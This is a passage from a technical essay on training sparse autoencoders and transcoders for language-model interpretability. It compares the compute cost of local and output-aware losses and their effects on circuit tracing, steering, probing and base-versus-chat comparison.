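A rough calculation supports this. One of their SAEs for the 9-billion-parameter model, with 131,072 features, processes a batch of 4,096 tokens in 45 milliseconds on eight TPU chips, so training on eight billion tokens takes about a day. The method used earlier for Gemma-2-2B gives about eight times as much compute for training the same SAE end to end at the middle layer, or eight days at the same efficiency. The release contains more than 2,000 SAEs and used over 20% of the compute that trained GPT-3, so eight times as much would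 have exceeded GPT-3's whole training run.

Ameisen and colleagues defend using a lot of compute up front, arguing that it is shared across all later circuit studies and that the resulting circuits are simpler and easier to interpret. But they used that compute to train features that write to many layers. In a model with L layers, such a feature has (L + 1)/2 decoder directions on average, while a per-layer feature has one. For the 26 layers of Gemma 3 1B, that is 13.5 times as many decoder weights. Google DeepMind released cross-layer transcoders only for its two smallest Gemma 3 models, and McDougall and colleagues initialized those transcoders from single-layer dictionaries to save training time.

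McDougall and colleagues say that the output finetune is meant to find features that matter to the model's predictions, but they don't explain why only a few dictionaries received it. Compute is unlikely to be the reason. A 25-million-token finetune adds about 2% to the compute for a 65,536-feature dictionary at the middle of Gemma-2-2B, trained on eight billion tokens of stored activations. The inconvenience of running the live model for each dictionary may be a bigger reason, and the mixed results on SAEBench may also have discouraged wider use.

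Local training saves less compute for smaller groups that do not store activations in advance. In a joint survey of circuit research by five organisations, Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that storing activations for one billion tokens from all layers of a one-billion-parameter Llama model would take more than 130 terabytes. They suggest that most researchers use a small buffer and refill it as training proceeds, which requires running the language model anyway. They also report that training without any shuffling was less stable but made little difference to the final result, which weakens one of the practical arguments against output losses.

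### A weight for the KL term

The finetune in Gemma Scope 2 generalises Karvonen's. Its loss is

(MSE + αβ KL) / (1 + β)

where α is again the ratio of MSE to KL and β is a weight that the researcher chooses. The gradient is then

MSE/(1 + β) × ∇ log(MSE × KL^β)

so each step pushes down the product of MSE and KL^β. With β = 1, this is Karvonen's loss. With β = 3, training accepts a rise of nearly 3% in squared error for a 1% fall in KL. The paper doesn't report which β its authors used, or whether they finetuned transcoders one at a time or together. The results from the four-layer model suggest that the second choice matters a great deal.

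### One budget for Gemma-2-2B

The earlier count gave 3.84 GFLOP per token for local training and 13.45 for end-to-end training, for a dictionary of 65,536 features at the middle of Gemma-2-2B. On 500 million tokens, an end-to-end run takes

500 million × 13.45 GFLOP = 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

and a local run with a 25-million-token finetune takes

475 million × 3.84 GFLOP + 25 million × 13.45 GFLOP = 2.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP

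The first run costs as much as 3.1 of the second kind. A researcher with 6.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOP could therefore choose among these:

| Purchase | Tokens | Features |
|---|---|---|
| One dictionary trained end to end | 500 million | 65,536 |
| Three dictionaries, each with its own local run and finetune | 500 million each | 65,536 each |
| Five at the same layer that share activations (3% over budget) | 500 million each | 65,536 each |
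| One local dictionary with a finetune and more text | 1.7 billion | 65,536 |
| One wider local dictionary with a finetune | 500 million | about 400,000 |

With Karvonen's measured saving of about half, the compute for one dictionary would train only two. His local phase didn't stop at the dictionary's layer, and including that extra compute in the same calculation gives 1.8. Stopping at the dictionary's layer accounts for most of the difference between two dictionaries and three.

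Karvonen also writes that savings can easily exceed 90% in other set-ups. In this example, reading the local activations from disk brings the saving to 82%, or to 91% for a dictionary of 16,384 features, whose updates take very little compute. But after a local run of 500 million tokens, the finetune more than doubles the compute needed for such a dictionary, because running the language model for 25 million tokens takes more compute than the entire local run. After a local run of four billion tokens, which Lieberum and colleagues used for this width, the finetune adds 16%.

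Sparse kernels, which McDougall and colleagues and the joint survey both describe, can also change the ratio because they skip the calculations for inactive features. In the ideal case, they would reduce the dictionary's compute in the example from 1.81 to about 0.30 GFLOP per token. The language model's passes would still take the same amount of compute, so the end-to-end run would take 5.1 times as much compute as the local one, up from 3.5. The real change would be smaller because memory speed limits these kernels.

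### Returns on more text, width and layers

No published study compares these ways of spending the same budget, so the case for any of them depends on separate experiments.

More training text improves a dictionary only up to a point, which the local SAE on GPT-2 small reached early. Wider dictionaries need more text. Lieberum and colleagues used four billion tokens for SAEs with 16,384 features and 16 billion for those with about a million. Multiplying the width by 64 and the text by four multiplies the total compute for updating the dictionary by 256.

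Wider SAEs caused a smaller rise in cross-entropy at the same sparsity. McDougall and colleagues found the same on Gemma 3, with little change in interpretability scores. Lieberum and colleagues caution that some of the extra features come from feature splitting, and it is unclear whether that makes the dictionary more useful. Ameisen and colleagues report lower reconstruction error and better interpretability scores from larger dictionaries, but they also trained the larger dictionaries for longer, so their results don't separate the effects of width and training length.

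A better activation function adds almost no compute. Lieberum and colleagues chose JumpReLU because it had shown slightly better fidelity at a given sparsity, though human raters found features from JumpReLU, TopK and Gated SAEs about equally easy to understand. The large gain came earlier, from abandoning the L1 penalty, and a researcher who still uses one should replace it before spending compute on a downstream-aware loss.

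Coverage is harder to value because it lets researchers study new questions rather than improve an existing measurement. A researcher can't trace a computation through 26 layers with one dictionary at layer 13, however good it is. Three ordinary dictionaries at different layers are more useful for this than one trained end to end, especially since the finetune matched end-to-end training on cross-entropy at all but the highest sparsity Karvonen tested.

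If only some dictionaries can be finetuned, those on the residual stream are probably the best candidates. Lieberum and colleagues found that residual stream SAEs raised cross-entropy more than SAEs on attention or MLP outputs, although they explained a similar share of the variance. They suspect this is because everything later layers receive passes through the residual stream, while a single block contributes only a small part of it.

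### Circuit tracing

Error nodes hold whatever a dictionary fails to reproduce, and the joint survey calls them "simply too prevalent" in many cases. Karvonen expected an output finetune to help with this, and Lindsey and colleagues tried one on GPT-2 with a skip-transcoder in every MLP.

One team inserted all its transcoders at once and trained them on KL divergence plus reconstruction error, with the two terms scaled to equal size. The KL divergence fell from 0.33 to 0.20, and the share of variance left unexplained barely changed, from 0.226 to 0.23. But the replacement score, the share of influence on the output that comes from the input through features rather than from error nodes, fell from 0.723 to 0.705, and the team dropped the idea.

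The two measures can disagree because KL depends on the net error, while the replacement score uses absolute values. Suppose features contribute a total of 1.4 to some output, and two error nodes contribute 0.3 and 0.2. The net error is 0.5 and the score is 1.4/1.9 = 0.74. If training changes the second error to −0.3, the net error falls to zero, but the score also falls, to 1.4/2.0 = 0.70. Transcoders that learn to cancel one another's errors would produce this pattern. Lindsey and colleagues don't test that explanation. They suggest giving reconstruction error more weight, or training on reconstruction error measured end to end.

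This is the most direct evidence on the question, but it is weak because it consists of a drop of 0.018 on one small model with one finetuning method. Inserting one transcoder at a time might have given a different result. Still, KL fell by 39% while the error nodes became slightly more influential, which suggests that KL is a poor guide to circuit quality.

The sparsity gained from output training also matters less here. The survey found that the best graphs came from using transcoders with five to ten times as many active features as the researcher finally wanted, and then pruning. Since pruning removes most of the features anyway, starting with half as many helps less than it did for reading activations directly.

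Ameisen and colleagues found that moving from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders improved results more than any other change in method. On one example prompt, the replacement score rose from 0.37 to 0.61. The survey also favours cross-layer transcoders at equal parameter counts, but describes per-layer ones as not dramatically worse.

The extra connections can also produce misleading explanations. On a prompt about Copenhagen, per-layer transcoders showed a seven-step path through successive Copenhagen features, which the cross-layer version collapsed into features at the first layer. If the original model does pass the concept along and strengthen it at each layer, the shorter explanation misdescribes the mechanism. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* demonstrates the problem in a toy model of Boolean logic whose true circuit is known. There, a cross-layer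 transcoder can replace a multi-step computation with a sum of one-step computations that give the same answer, and common sparsity penalties favor this replacement. The evidence from real language models is preliminary.

### How faithful published transcoders prove

The 50% agreement mentioned earlier for cross-layer transcoders comes from Anthropic's largest one for an 18-layer model. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately made the test hard by keeping only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text should be higher.

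Ameisen and colleagues also changed features and compared the original model's response with that of the replacement model, whose errors they had corrected for each prompt. One layer after the change, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, and the discrepancies grew from layer to layer. Larger dictionaries reconstruct activations better and agree with the original's output more often, but their responses to these changes matched the original's slightly worse in direction and clearly worse in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that freezing the normalisation is partly to blame for the errors in size.

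In *What Happens Inside Agent Memory?*, Mao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) provide an outside test by using published transcoders for Qwen-3 and Gemma 3 to study a system that stores facts from conversations. The model writes down facts, decides whether to add, update or delete stored ones, and later reads them to answer questions. For each operation, they traced circuits on some examples and switched off the ten most recurrent features on others. They compared the effect with that of switching off ten random active features from the same layers.

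In the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model, the traced features for the decision lowered the probability of the model's answer by 0.26 more than random ones did. For writing and reading, the difference was indistinguishable from zero. At four billion parameters, the effects were large for all three operations, between 0.37 and 0.70. The Gemma models followed the same order.

The replacement model for the smallest Qwen model agreed with the original's top prediction 98.7% of the time, even though the traced features for two of the three operations had no detectable effect. Mao and colleagues conclude that the small model hasn't yet developed circuits for those two operations, but the computation might instead be spread over more than ten features, or take place in attention, which their method holds fixed. The 98.7% isn't comparable with Anthropic's 50%, because the memory prompts stop just inside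 a structured field, where few continuations are plausible.

Locally trained transcoders can still be useful. *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph* trained a classifier to spot wrong reasoning steps from the structure of the circuits behind them. On arithmetic, it ranked a wrong step above a correct one 92% of the time, compared with 76% for the best method that used only the model's outputs or activations. On a set of school mathematics problems, the figures were 70% and 63%. The transcoders had no output term in their loss, so a local loss was good enough for this task. The study did not compare them with transcoders trained with an output term, so it doesn't show whether the local loss was the better choice.

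### Steering

The case for an output loss is strongest for steering, because steering is meant to change what the model produces. End-to-end SAEs also steered better in Kaneko and colleagues' comparison. That result is weak evidence about the short finetune, which mostly adjusts features that local training has already found.

Locally trained features can work for steering too. In the study of reasoning steps, changing individual transcoder features corrected some of the model's mistakes. But Mao and colleagues found that amplifying the features for writing and reading was fragile in the full memory system, so they used the features only to diagnose failures. Low output error doesn't guarantee good steering in either case, because it is measured with every feature at its normal strength, and steering changes those strengths. For a steering project, it makes sense to finetune a copy of an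 existing dictionary and keep whichever version steers better, since finetuning takes little compute compared with a large local run.

### Probing and the search for concepts

An output loss lets an SAE drop information the model doesn't use, so a researcher who wants to know what information is present at a layer has little reason to spend compute on one. The mixed results on sparse probing don't change this conclusion much.

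Greater width and changes to the local loss that add little compute look like better uses of the budget than downstream-aware losses. McDougall and colleagues penalised features that are active very often and could eliminate all those active on more than 10% of tokens. In their tests, features that activate rarely tended to be somewhat easier to interpret. They also used Matryoshka training, in which the first part of the dictionary has to reconstruct the activations without help from the rest. This favours broad features early in the dictionary and is meant to reduce feature absorption. Google DeepMind credits it with helping SAEs detect more useful concepts. None of these changes requires the later layers of the language model.

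### Comparing models

A low output error can hide what training changed in a model. Lieberum and colleagues applied SAEs trained on the base version of Gemma 2 9B to activations from its chat version. Cross-entropy rose almost as little as it did with SAEs trained on the chat model, but the base model's SAEs explained noticeably less of the variance.

They suggest this is because chat training mostly reweights existing features and adds some new ones that have little effect on the next token. Missing those new features would raise reconstruction error but barely change cross-entropy. A researcher comparing the two models would most want to find these features, but training a dictionary on KL alone would do little to make it learn them.

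To make base and chat models easier to compare, McDougall and colleagues started each chat-model SAE in Gemma Scope 2 from the corresponding base-model SAE and continued training it on conversations, so most features still correspond. Two dictionaries trained only on KL from separate random starts would differ even if the models were identical. An output term in the loss makes more sense for comparing whole generated answers, as with the adapters for reasoning models.
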